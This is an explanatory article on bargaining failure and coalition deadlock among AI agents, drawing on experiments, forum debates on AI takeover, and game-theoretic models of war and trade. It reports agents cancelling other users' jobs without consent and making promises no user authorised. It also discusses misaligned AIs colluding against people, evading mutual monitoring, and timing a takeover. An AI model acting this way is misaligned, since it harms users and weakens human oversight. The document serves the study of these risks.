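# Bargaining failure and coalition deadlock among advanced AI systems

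## What bargaining failure and coalition deadlock are

A bargaining failure occurs when parties reach no deal, or a wasteful one, although an available deal would have left all of them better off. Social scientists use the idea to explain strikes, lawsuits and wars. More recently, researchers in the field of cooperative AI have applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal. Today these agents are usually built on language models. Coalition deadlock is a form of bargaining failure among three or more parties, in which the parties form groups that cannot agree and nothing gets decided.

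Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, each work for a different owner and share a machine. The machine offers 100 units of computing time overnight, ten an hour for ten hours, and unclaimed time is lost. It will run any schedule that all three systems sign. Until they sign one, it gives each system two units an hour, and the other four are lost. Every owner has more work than the machine can do, so each system tries to get as many units as it can.

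If the three never sign, each ends the night with 20 units and 40 go to waste. Those 20 units are each system's disagreement point, which is what a party gets without a deal. Every system would do better with an even split of about 33 units each, or with 50 for A and 25 each for B and C. Moving from the disagreement point to either split is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Many such splits exist, but the systems rank them differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), following the economist Thomas Schelling, calls a situation a bargaining problem when agreement benefits all the parties but different agreements benefit them to different degrees.

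A deal can increase the total number of units used without being a Pareto improvement. Giving A 70 units and B and C 15 each uses the whole machine, but B and C would do better with no deal. Giving each of them 30 units leaves all three better off than the default, but ten units sit idle that could go to one of them without taking any from the others. A division lies on the Pareto frontier when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Here the frontier consists of every division that uses all 100 units.

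Now suppose A and B talk privately and agree to sign only a schedule that gives them 38 units each and leaves C with 24. They have formed a coalition, a set of parties that agree to act together towards the rest. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that a third party typically gives at least one pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the party left over. C would gain four units by accepting, but it holds out for a third of the machine, while A and B keep to their pact. This is deadlock, a bargaining failure in which no party changes its position and the matter stays undecided or passes to a default. By morning each system has 20 units, though either the pact's terms or the even split would have given all three more.

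C is a veto player because the machine needs C's signature, so C can block the others. If two signatures were enough, A and B could share the machine without C, and C's best hope would be to win one of them over with a better offer. That would start a cycle of shifting majorities.

### No deal, a late deal and a fight

A failure to agree can mean no deal, a late deal or a fight. If the systems make no deal all night, they get 20 units each and lose 40 between them. If they sign an even split after five hours, each gets ten units from the default period plus a third of the remaining 50, nearly 27 in all, and the group loses 20 units to the delay. In a fight, the parties also damage each other. If A and B cancel C's running jobs and C retaliates, each system may finish with less useful work than it would have done with its 20 default units. A fight can therefore leave every system below the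 disagreement point, which cannot happen if they simply fail to agree. A fight can also end in a deal, so a single dispute may include a stall, a fight and a late settlement in turn.

Counting only open fights misses most of the disputes in human wage bargaining. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) examined 5,002 US contract negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Strikes occurred in 10 per cent of them and lockouts in 0.4 per cent. Another 47 per cent had what Cramton and Tracy call a holdout, in which workers stay on the job under the expired contract while talks continue. Strikes therefore made up less than a fifth of the disputes. The median holdout lasted 32 days and the median strike 27. A holdout resembles the stall over the machine, because default terms apply and some value is lost, for instance when workers do only what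 the expired contract requires.

AI agents already use some of the tactics of a fight. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a close relative of the 100-unit case, in which 4 to 16 researchers each had their own agent and the agents shared an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never did. However, runs with such takeovers usually scored higher in total value than runs of the same scenario without them. This is possible because a takeover can waste less than a stall, even when it leaves its victim worse off.

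### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most widely used vocabulary for failures among AI agents comes from a Cooperative AI Foundation report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The report sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone outside the group would want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents that share a goal. Two agents that each seek the same prize for themselves do not meet this definition, because their goals are symmetric rather than shared. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of an old model, GPT-3.5, on different driving rules. One learned the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian practice of pulling left. Both had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared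 with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

Conflict here means any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly differ. This includes war and litigation, but also overfishing a shared lake without any open dispute. One example is GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the 15 models sustained the shared resource in only 54 per cent of runs. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is more useful as an illustration of conflict than as a measure of what current models can do.

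Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. For example, many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 on. Where two stations competed and the algorithms spread, margins rose by 28 per cent at drivers' expense. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together.

The machine can host all three. If A, B and C worked for one owner and cared only about that owner's total output, but all booked the same hour, they would be miscoordinating. The standoff over C's share is conflict, even though no one attacks anyone. If the three agreed on a schedule that shut out a fourth user with an equal right to the machine, they would be colluding. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one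 another, but warn that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse, because the agents' own incentives cause the harm in those cases.

Real groups do not always fit a single category. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents with one job each chose between two servers, one able to finish six jobs and the other two. The agents could not send messages. When agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 were shown proof that the larger server had just recovered from a failure, all nine chose it in every one of 24 trials. Six jobs were finished and the smaller server sat idle. If two agents had chosen the smaller server, both would certainly have finished, and each of the other seven would have had a six in seven chance instead of six in nine. By the definitions, this counts as conflict because each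 agent wanted only its own job done, but the agents never bargained or disagreed over terms, and the smaller server went unused because they had no way to choose differently from one another.

A stall can also come from inaction. In the shared-budget experiment, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think this was probably because nobody took responsibility for setting priorities. Such a team looks like a deadlocked one from outside, but a deadlocked team's transcripts contain offers and refusals.

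### The claim in four premises

The worry about coalition deadlock among advanced AI systems depends on a chain of premises:

1. Several AI systems of comparable strength exist, with different goals.
2. They group into rival coalitions and not into a single one.
3. The coalitions fail to agree, although a deal better for all of them is available.
4. The failure lasts long enough to matter.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent.

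Premise 1 would gain support if no system could impose its plan on the others and systems kept pursuing different goals when their instructions left them discretion. It would lose support if one system became far more powerful than the others, or if the leading systems turned out to have similar goals. Most experiments create different goals by assigning each agent a different user or task. This is enough to create a bargaining problem, but it provides little evidence about whether the systems' goals would differ without the assignment.

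Groups that hold together over time and turn down good offers from outside would support premise 2. A single bloc that includes everyone would count against it, as would pairings that dissolve whenever a better bid arrives. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) found evidence on both sides. Five coding agents, each with its own program to rebuild and its own deadline, negotiated for turns on one machine. Agents running Claude Opus 5 formed coalitions in 14 per cent of negotiation rounds, and those running the Chinese model GLM-5.3 did so in 27 per cent. Pacts that shut out a rival with a comparable request were rarer, at most 6 per cent for any model. The older and smaller models formed no coalitions, and neither did GLM-5.3 agents that could not remember earlier rounds. Coalitions could also collapse into bidding wars late in a run. This is decent evidence that agents pair up without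 being told to, and weaker evidence for lasting blocs.

Premise 3 is hard to establish because it requires identifying a particular deal that every coalition should have preferred. A low total score is not enough. In the shared-budget experiment, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while a single agent serving all the users achieved 64 per cent. The teams clearly lost much value, but the score adds up value across users, and a single agent can raise the total by giving some users very little, as in the 70/15/15 split. A stricter test is whether each user would have preferred the single agent's plan to what the team delivered.

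High intelligence does not settle whether premise 3 is true. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats good bargaining as a distinct skill that capable agents need not acquire, and cites the wars humans have fought despite their intelligence. Even skilled, rational parties can fail to reach a good deal when they hide what they know or cannot commit to keeping their promises. The premise would be less plausible if coalitions with real differences repeatedly reached efficient terms without an outside authority writing them.

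Premise 4 needs a time limit, and the limit depends on what is at stake. Five weeks of working under an old contract may cost a firm little, while A, B and C lose a fifth of the night's computing time if they go five hours without a schedule. AI systems can also exchange offers far faster than people, which can both encourage holding out and limit the resulting waste. If a round of offers takes one second, each extra round of refusal wastes about a thousandth of a unit across the three systems, so they lose almost nothing by holding out for a better share. Yet a thousand such rounds fit into 17 minutes and waste barely more than one unit. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) makes the point about delays that waste little, using a mathematical model of parties that sign and cancel binding agreements. In that model, three players always end up in one coalition of everybody, provided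 that they can make side payments of any size. Larger groups either do the same or form and dissolve smaller blocs forever, though whether that endless cycle can happen is an open question. On those assumptions A, B and C would sign eventually, but the proof does not guarantee that they would sign before morning.

A stall would support premise 4 if it lasted until the thing in dispute had lost its value, or if it tempted some party to use force, but not if an easy fix ended it. In a second experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents competing to get software changes into a release achieved 81 per cent of the best plan's value. Telling the Claude Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority brought them to about 97 per cent. That fix needed a manager whose ranking all the agents would accept, and rival owners may not have one.

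### Why both answers matter

If the four premises hold, the mildest result is idle resources, such as a night of computing time lost because the systems couldn't agree on a schedule. The potential harm grows with the importance of the decisions people have handed over to the systems, so a stall over a power grid or a military crisis could be far worse. The longer a stall lasts, the stronger the incentive for one side to break it by force.

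AI systems that reach agreement easily can also cause harm. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperating can hurt people outside the cooperating group, and these may include the agents' own users. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, agents sometimes gave up a better slot on the machine to keep a promise to another agent, even though no user had authorised the promise. Several AI safety methods, such as having one model check another's work, also rely on AI systems not cooperating.

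People's share of the gains is at risk too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans and AI as bargaining parties whose shares depend on their disagreement points, meaning what each would get without a deal. In the model, people's leverage comes from what they supply, such as labour and chips, and from the losses they can impose. If AI systems could reliably make deals with one another, they might get more of those supplies from each other, which would weaken people's bargaining position.

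## Arguments about whether AI systems would form one coalition or several

Most of the debate over whether AI systems would unite or split has taken place in essays and comment threads, many of them on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The writers usually discuss future systems more capable than people, and many assume that at least some of these systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend.

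Four possible outcomes recur in these arguments. AI systems might unite against people, or split into one bloc that sides with people and another that does not. They might also fight each other without forming lasting alliances, or keep bargaining within human law and markets without ever dividing into sides.

### One coalition against people

One proposal for controlling misaligned systems is to set them against each other, for instance by having each one supervise the rest. If their goals differ from ours, they probably differ from each other's too, so no system has any reason to protect another. Thane Ruthenis argued against this plan in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023; "AGI" means artificial general intelligence). The argument needs three premises: the systems are about equally strong and want resources that people hold; each would gain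 more by seizing those resources jointly than by serving people; and they can strike a deal that people can neither join nor outbid. Most of the post argues that such a deal is possible.

Ruthenis argues that capable AI systems would conspire without exchanging a message because they would reason alike. For any goal and situation, some action serves the goal best, and as systems get better at finding that action, their ways of reasoning should converge. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking, as you could predict an exact copy of yourself. Two exact copies choosing between joining a conspiracy and betraying it will choose alike, so either both join or both betray, and both do better if both join. Ruthenis thinks capable systems would see this and join. People reason differently, so they could not take part.

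The argument about copies extends poorly to rivals, because systems that reason alike but want different things do not face the same choice. In the example of the shared machine, A and B could predict each other perfectly and still each want the larger share. Knowing each other's demands would not determine which of them gives way.

A commenter on the post objected on more practical grounds that developers can run a model as a service that answers a short request and keeps no memory of it, so the model has no information about who asked or whether anyone was watching. Kumar and colleagues' results give this some support, since the GLM-5.3 agents they tested formed no coalitions without memory. But an agent without memory is also much less useful for long jobs.

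Ruthenis also expects superintelligent systems, those far beyond human ability, to be able to specify their own goals exactly and check each other's code. They could then build a joint successor that serves a mix of their goals. But they would have to trust that successor. Gatlen suggests in *AI 2027 Response* that AIs may fear misalignment even in their own direct successors, and a successor designed with a rival gives them more to fear. Ruthenis concedes that each system might try to sabotage the design in its own favour, but replies that people sometimes conclude treaties despite the same temptation.

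Ruthenis considers both arguments plausible but unnecessary, because a simpler one is enough: AI systems could negotiate with each other faster and more often than with people. The post illustrates this with a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for something. Before that nation next meets the tribe, its envoys meet their rivals many times. They hint at the tribe's offer to win some other point, and the rivals work out what is happening and make a better offer. The two nations end up dividing the land, although they hate each other more than they dislike the tribe. The tribe loses out because each round of talks lets the participants shift the deal slightly in their favour, and it takes part in few rounds.

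This explains how the systems could find a deal, but not why the deal must leave people out. A system that talks quickly to its rivals can also tell people what it learns. Tom Davidson made this point in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses a widely read scenario of AI takeover. Lukas Finnveden had written that several misaligned superintelligences would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not deal with some group of people instead, since a single defector could inform on all the others. Davidson also argued that AI systems would communicate with each other no better than they do with people. People can also back their promises with courts, whereas a system that is plotting to break the law gives its fellow plotters reason to distrust it. Davidson compared this to revolutions whose leaders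 turn on each other once the rule of law has gone.

Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't make a good enough offer. Even if credible promises of a large share of all future resources would prevent a takeover, Finnveden put the chance that people would make them below 50 per cent. At some level of AI ability, people might also be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth. In the same thread, Ruthenis argued that people could not make any real deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither verify nor enforce it.

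Davidson answered that the offer need not be large if each additional unit of resources is worth less to the system than the last. Finnveden agreed, and said that the original claim concerned resource-hungry systems. This distinction greatly changes what people would have to offer. Suppose three systems have a 90 per cent chance of a successful joint takeover, would split the proceeds equally, and get nothing if they fail. A system that wants as much as possible can expect 30 per cent of everything from the plot. To win it over, people would have to promise more than 30 per cent if it trusted them fully, and more than 60 per cent if it thought they had a 50 per cent chance of keeping their promise. A system that could do all it wants with 1 per cent would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal through the plot, so an offer of 1 per cent would win it over if it was more than 90 per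 cent sure of receiving it. To win over this second kind of system, people would mainly have to be trustworthy.

### A human-friendly bloc and its rivals

Another commenter told Ruthenis that the post had argued against the wrong position. The commenter held that misaligned systems have little in common with each other, because they are selfish, seek power and have more or less random goals. Partly aligned systems share a partial concern for people, which gives them a focal point, an outcome that each party expects the others to settle on. The commenter expected them to form a coalition around it, and the misaligned systems to form a counter-coalition in response.

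The commenter cited the Second World War as a precedent, in which the Allies had democracy as their focal point, while the Axis was a coalition of necessity whose members would probably have fought each other after a victory. The war is good evidence that a common threat can produce two large blocs, but weaker evidence that values decide who joins which. The Soviet Union began the war in a pact with Germany and ended it fighting beside the democracies, and the commenter noted that it was in conflict with the West as soon as the war was over. By that precedent, a misaligned system might join the human side for as long as it feared another system more.

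For this argument to work, some of the strongest systems must be at least partly aligned. How likely that is depends on whether systems fail independently. In a draft on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the rest, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be advocates for people, and people can join coalitions as small states do. They tentatively conclude that many systems are safer than one. Their main reservation is that long wars among the systems could kill people as bystanders, and if such wars were likely enough, having one system might be the better choice.

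Their arithmetic assumes that the chances are independent. On that assumption, the chance that at least one system is aligned is about 65 per cent with ten systems and about 88 per cent with twenty. If all the systems succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many there are. In the thread on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski gave a reason to expect something closer to the second case: even with hundreds of leading AI companies, all of them would be using similar methods and data.

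Similar training could also make misaligned systems resemble each other. If the same methods favour the same shortcuts, many systems could end up with the same simple stand-in for what people wanted, whereas random training failures would give each system its own odd goal. Whether a shared stand-in would unite the systems depends on what it is. Two systems that both want the world full of paperclips share a goal, but two that each want money for themselves are competitors.

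Even if one developer produces an aligned system, it may come too late. Kokotajlo expects alignment work to set a developer back by more than three months, which could be decisive if progress is very fast. Davidson thought even a six-month delay would be tolerable, because building robots, factories and weapons takes years.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes two such blocs in a detailed fictional scenario. A misaligned American system, Agent-4, arranges for Chinese hackers to steal it and allies itself with a misaligned Chinese system, later called Deep-2. The United States and an aligned system, Elara-3, oppose them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so the pact holds. The two allies put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent and offer a settlement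 instead. Deep-2 would get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, and people would keep Earth and the remaining quarter. Elara-3 accepts these terms, although its side would probably win a war, because unlike its opponents it cares about the deaths a war would cause.

So rival coalitions need not end in deadlock, and the side that minds a breakdown more may concede a lot to avoid one. Even this settlement requires the parties to switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power until they can build chips that enforce it. The scenario's author says that the deal could just as well have collapsed into a world war, and that the peaceful branch was chosen largely because it was easier to model. The story helps show which conditions an agreement would need, but it provides no evidence of how often they would be met.

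### Did colonial powers cooperate?

Ruthenis's story of the tribe relies on the claim that rival colonisers coordinated to exploit the people they found. The commenter who brought up the Second World War disagreed, saying that colonisers raced and fought each other and cooperated very little, while local peoples picked sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised came out ahead by playing both sides. The commenter did not claim that they usually did, but said that outcomes varied widely. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and their choice of colonial allies seems to have mattered. Even the Cherokee, though, lost most of their homeland when the United States expelled them in the 1830s.

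The commenter's claim about what the colonisers did is better supported, but it is less reassuring than it might seem. Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes how the Spanish took over the Inca empire partly through alliances with local generals and puppet rulers. The Spanish then fought each other for a while but kept control of the empire. Strong parties can therefore ruin a weaker one without ever forming a coalition, if the weaker one cannot take advantage of their quarrels.

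Some alliances in the same history joined the strong with the weak, though neither side of the exchange dwells on this. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that Hernán Cortés could hardly have beaten the Aztecs without the local peoples who opposed them. An AI faction in a hurry might likewise recruit people by rewarding its friends or terrorising everyone else. Each coalition would then include both AIs and people, so it would be wrong to describe the sides as "AI against humanity".

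Analogies between AI systems and colonial powers are weakest on two points. The most capable AI system can be copied thousands of times, which Spain could not do with its best general. Humans also build AI systems and choose what to train them to do, while the Aztecs had no such control over the Spanish.

### A fight of all against all

Some people expect no lasting coalition. Suppose one system wants to turn everything into paperclips and another wants to turn everything into pencils. Neither can fully succeed while the other survives, so any alliance between them would be temporary. Rivals could also multiply quickly, because a new version of a system with a slightly different goal would compete with the old one.

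A simple model treats this as a problem of timing. A system's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating people, *P*, divided by the number of equally matched systems, itself included, that then fight each other, *N*. Waiting raises both numbers. Suppose that the system starts alone with a 1 per cent chance of defeating people, and that this chance doubles every year while the number of contenders grows by half. After about six and a half years it is sure to defeat people but is one of about fifteen contenders, so waiting has raised its overall chance to about 7 per cent. If the growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls by a quarter every year, and it does best to attack immediately, with a 1 per cent chance. Systems that improve slowly would therefore attack first and usually fail, and their failures would warn people. The essay on Cortés gives a historical version of this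 argument. Spanish power in the Americas was growing, so Spain stood to gain by waiting, but Cortés wanted to be the conqueror and could not count on being first if he waited.

The model leaves out defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include it and reach a different conclusion about the effect of additional rivals. In their basic version, the leading system ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare and a defence that takes 3, the leader almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, its chance drops to about 0.3 per cent. Adding more systems makes an attack less attractive, since the attacker must beat every one of them and may be attacked itself in the meantime. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages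 attack. More rivals may therefore encourage or discourage an early strike, depending largely on whether defence works.

A temporary alliance can also fail because its members are tempted to betray each other. Suppose that two systems are preparing to take over together. If both keep waiting, they can expect 50 points each. If one strikes early, it gets 51 and its partner gets 10. If both strike, they get 20 each. Each does better by striking whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 30 points fewer than if both had waited. But betraying a patient partner gains only one point. If each attacker lost two points for striking, for example through damage to its reputation with other systems, each would do better to wait if it expected the other to wait. The pair would still have to trust each other, since each would do better to strike if it expected the other to strike.

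The usual objection to the prediction of a free-for-all is that the systems could agree on a mixed goal. If one wants red paperclips and another wants blue ones, they could settle for 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, in line with their strength, instead of fighting. Sceptics reply that two powerful AIs could not sign a contract that guarantees peace, just as two human superpowers cannot, because each would keep scheming for a larger share. Defenders of the mixed goal answer that people cannot prove what they intend, whereas AI systems might be able to. Hidden information and unenforceable promises cause many human wars, so the case for a mixed goal depends largely on whether AI systems can overcome these problems. If they cannot, they may still form shifting coalitions rather than each fight all the others. All the other systems have a reason to gang up on whichever one is close to winning,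 and even to help people stop it, so coalitions would keep forming against the current leader and dissolving as the lead changed.

### Gradual change within law and markets

In the three positions so far, AI systems choose sides at a moment when they are already strong enough to overturn the existing order. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, doubts that such a moment will come. He thinks that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and will grow step by step, at different speeds in different systems. He expects some systems to eventually coordinate far better than people, but not as an automatic result of greater intelligence. He also expects people to hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do, so in his view people don't have to solve the problem of a flawlessly united AI coalition while they are still in charge.

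Barnett also argues that parties with different goals and unequal power regularly end up with laws, compromise and trade, because war is usually worse even for the powerful. Barnett adds that a minority that coordinates unusually well does not normally bring down a legal system. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett proposes letting AI systems own their labour, so that they have something to gain from the system and people can gain from trading with them. If alignment turns out to be easy, the policy has little downside, since aligned AIs could give their earnings to people.

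Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* takes the opposing view that AIs will coordinate far more easily and on a larger scale than people, for example by merging their goals. One reason to think so is that a developer can run millions of copies of a model and update them all together, which no army or company can do with its staff. Coordination among the copies of one model could therefore jump, even if coordination between different models improved slowly. There might then be about as many blocs as leading developers. However, copies that serve different users do not automatically cooperate, as the teams of Claude Opus 5 agents in the shared-budget experiment showed.

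Forum users have also asked why anyone should expect AIs to coordinate well. A large obstacle to human cooperation is deciding how to split the gains, and smarter parties still have to split them. One answer is that coordination is a competitive advantage, so developers will select for it and can search a far wider range of possible minds than evolution did. But developers may also sacrifice coordination for other abilities. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a reason to think that current training methods make this sacrifice. Developers mostly train agents to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Other adaptive agents change that world, so a system that is very good at solving tasks alone may cooperate badly.

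This supports Barnett's point that intelligence does not guarantee coordination, but it also counts against the hope of peaceful trade, which needs systems that can cooperate. A critic of Barnett's view objected that gradual growth can still end with AIs that act as one agent. Barnett replied that people would see the concentration building up and could pull back before the harm became extreme. This reply assumes they would recognise it in time and be willing to give up the benefits. Law also protects the weaker party only while the stronger ones expect to keep needing it. A system that expects to be far stronger in ten years has less reason to keep a bargain based on its current strength.

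### Questions of fact and assumptions about goals

Ruthenis and those who expect a free-for-all assume much the same AI systems, with incompatible goals and unlimited wants. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether such rivals could make binding promises. That is mostly a factual question about what AI systems can verify about each other.

Davidson and Ruthenis contradict each other about communication, and a fairly simple experiment could test their claims. Researchers could have several agents and a person bargain over a fixed sum, give the agents more and more private rounds between their meetings with the person, and see whether the person's share falls. They could also offer each agent a reward for exposing a pact among the others, and find out how large and how credible the reward has to be. Comparing models from different developers would show how alike their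 goals are, and repeating coordination tests on each new generation would show whether the ability grows smoothly. The results would apply most directly to the models tested, and a misaligned system waiting for a better moment might reject every pact it was offered in a laboratory.

Even if the facts about communication and commitment were settled, people could still disagree about the systems' goals. Whether people could buy off a misaligned system depends on whether there is a limit to what it wants. A bloc formed around human interests needs members that care about people at least a little, and how much it would concede depends on how much it wants to avoid war, as with Elara-3. The writers mostly assume these goals instead of deriving them from how developers train AI, and someone who assumes different goals can often reach the opposite conclusion while accepting every step of the argument.

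## Why two rational parties can fail to agree

Whether rival AI systems could strike deals depends largely on what they can hide from each other and what they can promise. Economists and political scientists have long studied both questions with two-party models. They start by asking why bargaining ever fails, since a fight or a stall destroys part of what the parties want. Some deal must therefore leave both better off, and rational parties should find it.

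Suppose that systems A and B dispute 100 units of computing time. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side uses up 15 units in the fight whoever wins. Both agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 units to A on average, and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 45 and 75 units to a fight. This range is 30 units wide, which equals the total they would use up by fighting.

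Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved that there is always a range of settlements both sides prefer to war if they agree on the odds of winning, neither enjoys gambling, and they can divide the prize however they like. An explanation of a war must therefore say what kept the two sides from settling, not just that each expected to gain more than it lost. Fearon found three possible reasons: the parties hide what they know, they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal, or they cannot split the prize.

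All of these can arise even if A and B are both aligned, in the sense that each does exactly what its owners want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) likewise argues that this kind of alignment is not enough to prevent conflicts the owners would not endorse.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Now suppose that A still rates its chance of winning at 60 per cent, but B rates its own at 80. A will accept no less than 45 units and B no less than 65. These minimums total 110, so no division of 100 units satisfies both. If B instead rated its chance at 65 per cent, it would accept 50 units, and the two could bargain over the remaining five. The bargaining range disappears only when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100 per cent by more than the combined cost of fighting, which is 30 points here.

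Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances in a conflict. If they disagree, one must know something the other does not, and each should take the other's confidence as a warning. They could pool their information and settle, but each can gain by bluffing, and revealing the truth may weaken the party that does so. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces on both sides, but could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

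Hidden costs can cause a fight even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose that A and B are in dispute over 100 units, and that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning them all in a fight that would cost it 15. A does not know whether the fight would cost B 5 units or 25. B will fight if A leaves it less than 35 units in the first case, or less than 15 in the second. B will therefore accept a demand for 65 units in either case, but will accept a demand for 85 only if its costs are high. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are, demanding 85 gives it 69 units on average, which is more than the 65 it could get for certain. A therefore demands 85 and takes a 40 per cent risk of a fight.

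A cannot solve this problem by asking, because B would say its costs were low even if they were high. To be believed, B must do something it would avoid if its costs were high, such as mobilising, and that can itself lead to a fight. B can also signal low costs by refusing to settle, as human factions do in wars of attrition.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the example, A makes the same demand whichever kind of B it faces, so whether they fight depends on which kind B is, and A cannot see that. A good theory of AI bargaining might similarly predict how often disputes end badly without predicting which ones will.

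In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies these models to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree more than usual about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. For example, a score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a chance of victory. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings, their inner workings reveal little about their plans, and there are no earlier AI wars to learn from. These reasons apply equally to a dispute between two AI systems.

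Some of Goldstein's other reasons apply less well to two AI systems. People may see AI systems as docile tools and assume they would certainly win a conflict with them, but one AI system is less likely to make this mistake about another. People and AI systems may also analyse evidence differently, though this problem should be smaller for two systems trained on similar data by similar methods.

But similar reasoning does not help if each system is biased in its own favour. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten language models and privately asked each debater to estimate its chance of winning. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides put their own chance above 75 per cent. With estimates like these, A and B would each demand more than 60 of the 100 units. Even when models debated identical copies of themselves, their average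 confidence rose from 64 to 75 per cent over three rounds. When they were told that their chance was 50 per cent, it rose only from 50 to 57 per cent, and no debate had both sides above 75 per cent.

These models are now well out of date, and a debate with nothing at stake is only loosely comparable to a fight. Still, the models improved when they were told the odds, which suggests that an estimate from a source both systems trust could help keep a deal possible.

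AI systems might also be able to prove things that Japan could not, such as their costs or goals, by opening their code or records to inspection. This would work less well for strengths that depend on secrecy. If B has found a flaw in A's security, B can prove it only by showing A the flaw, which A will then fix. Hidden information may therefore be a smaller problem when AI systems bargain over prices and schedules than when they threaten each other.

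### Worthwhile trades that never happen

Hidden information can block a deal even when neither side can threaten the other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved this for a sale with one seller, one buyer and one object. Each party knows what the object is worth to itself but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, any value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap.

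Their theorem says that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, provided that:

- each party reveals only what it is in its interest to reveal
- neither takes part if it expects to lose by doing so
- no outsider subsidises the trade.

A sealed-bid game, also called a double auction, shows how the loss arises. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a version in which the seller and buyer each submit a price. They trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and otherwise they do not trade.

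Suppose the object may be worth anything from 0 to 1 dollar to each party, with every value equally likely. The seller has a reason to ask for more than the object is worth to it, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. In one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party can improve on alone, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 25 cents, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus about 8 cents. If the object is worth 40 cents to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 52 cents and the buyer offers about 48. The offer is below the asking price, so they do not trade, although any price between 40 and 60 cents would have benefited both.

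In this equilibrium, they trade only when the gap between their values is at least a quarter of a dollar. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they capture about 84 per cent (27/32) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure does better in this case without a subsidy. Making every worthwhile trade happen would take an average subsidy of about 17 cents, which equals the expected gain from trade.

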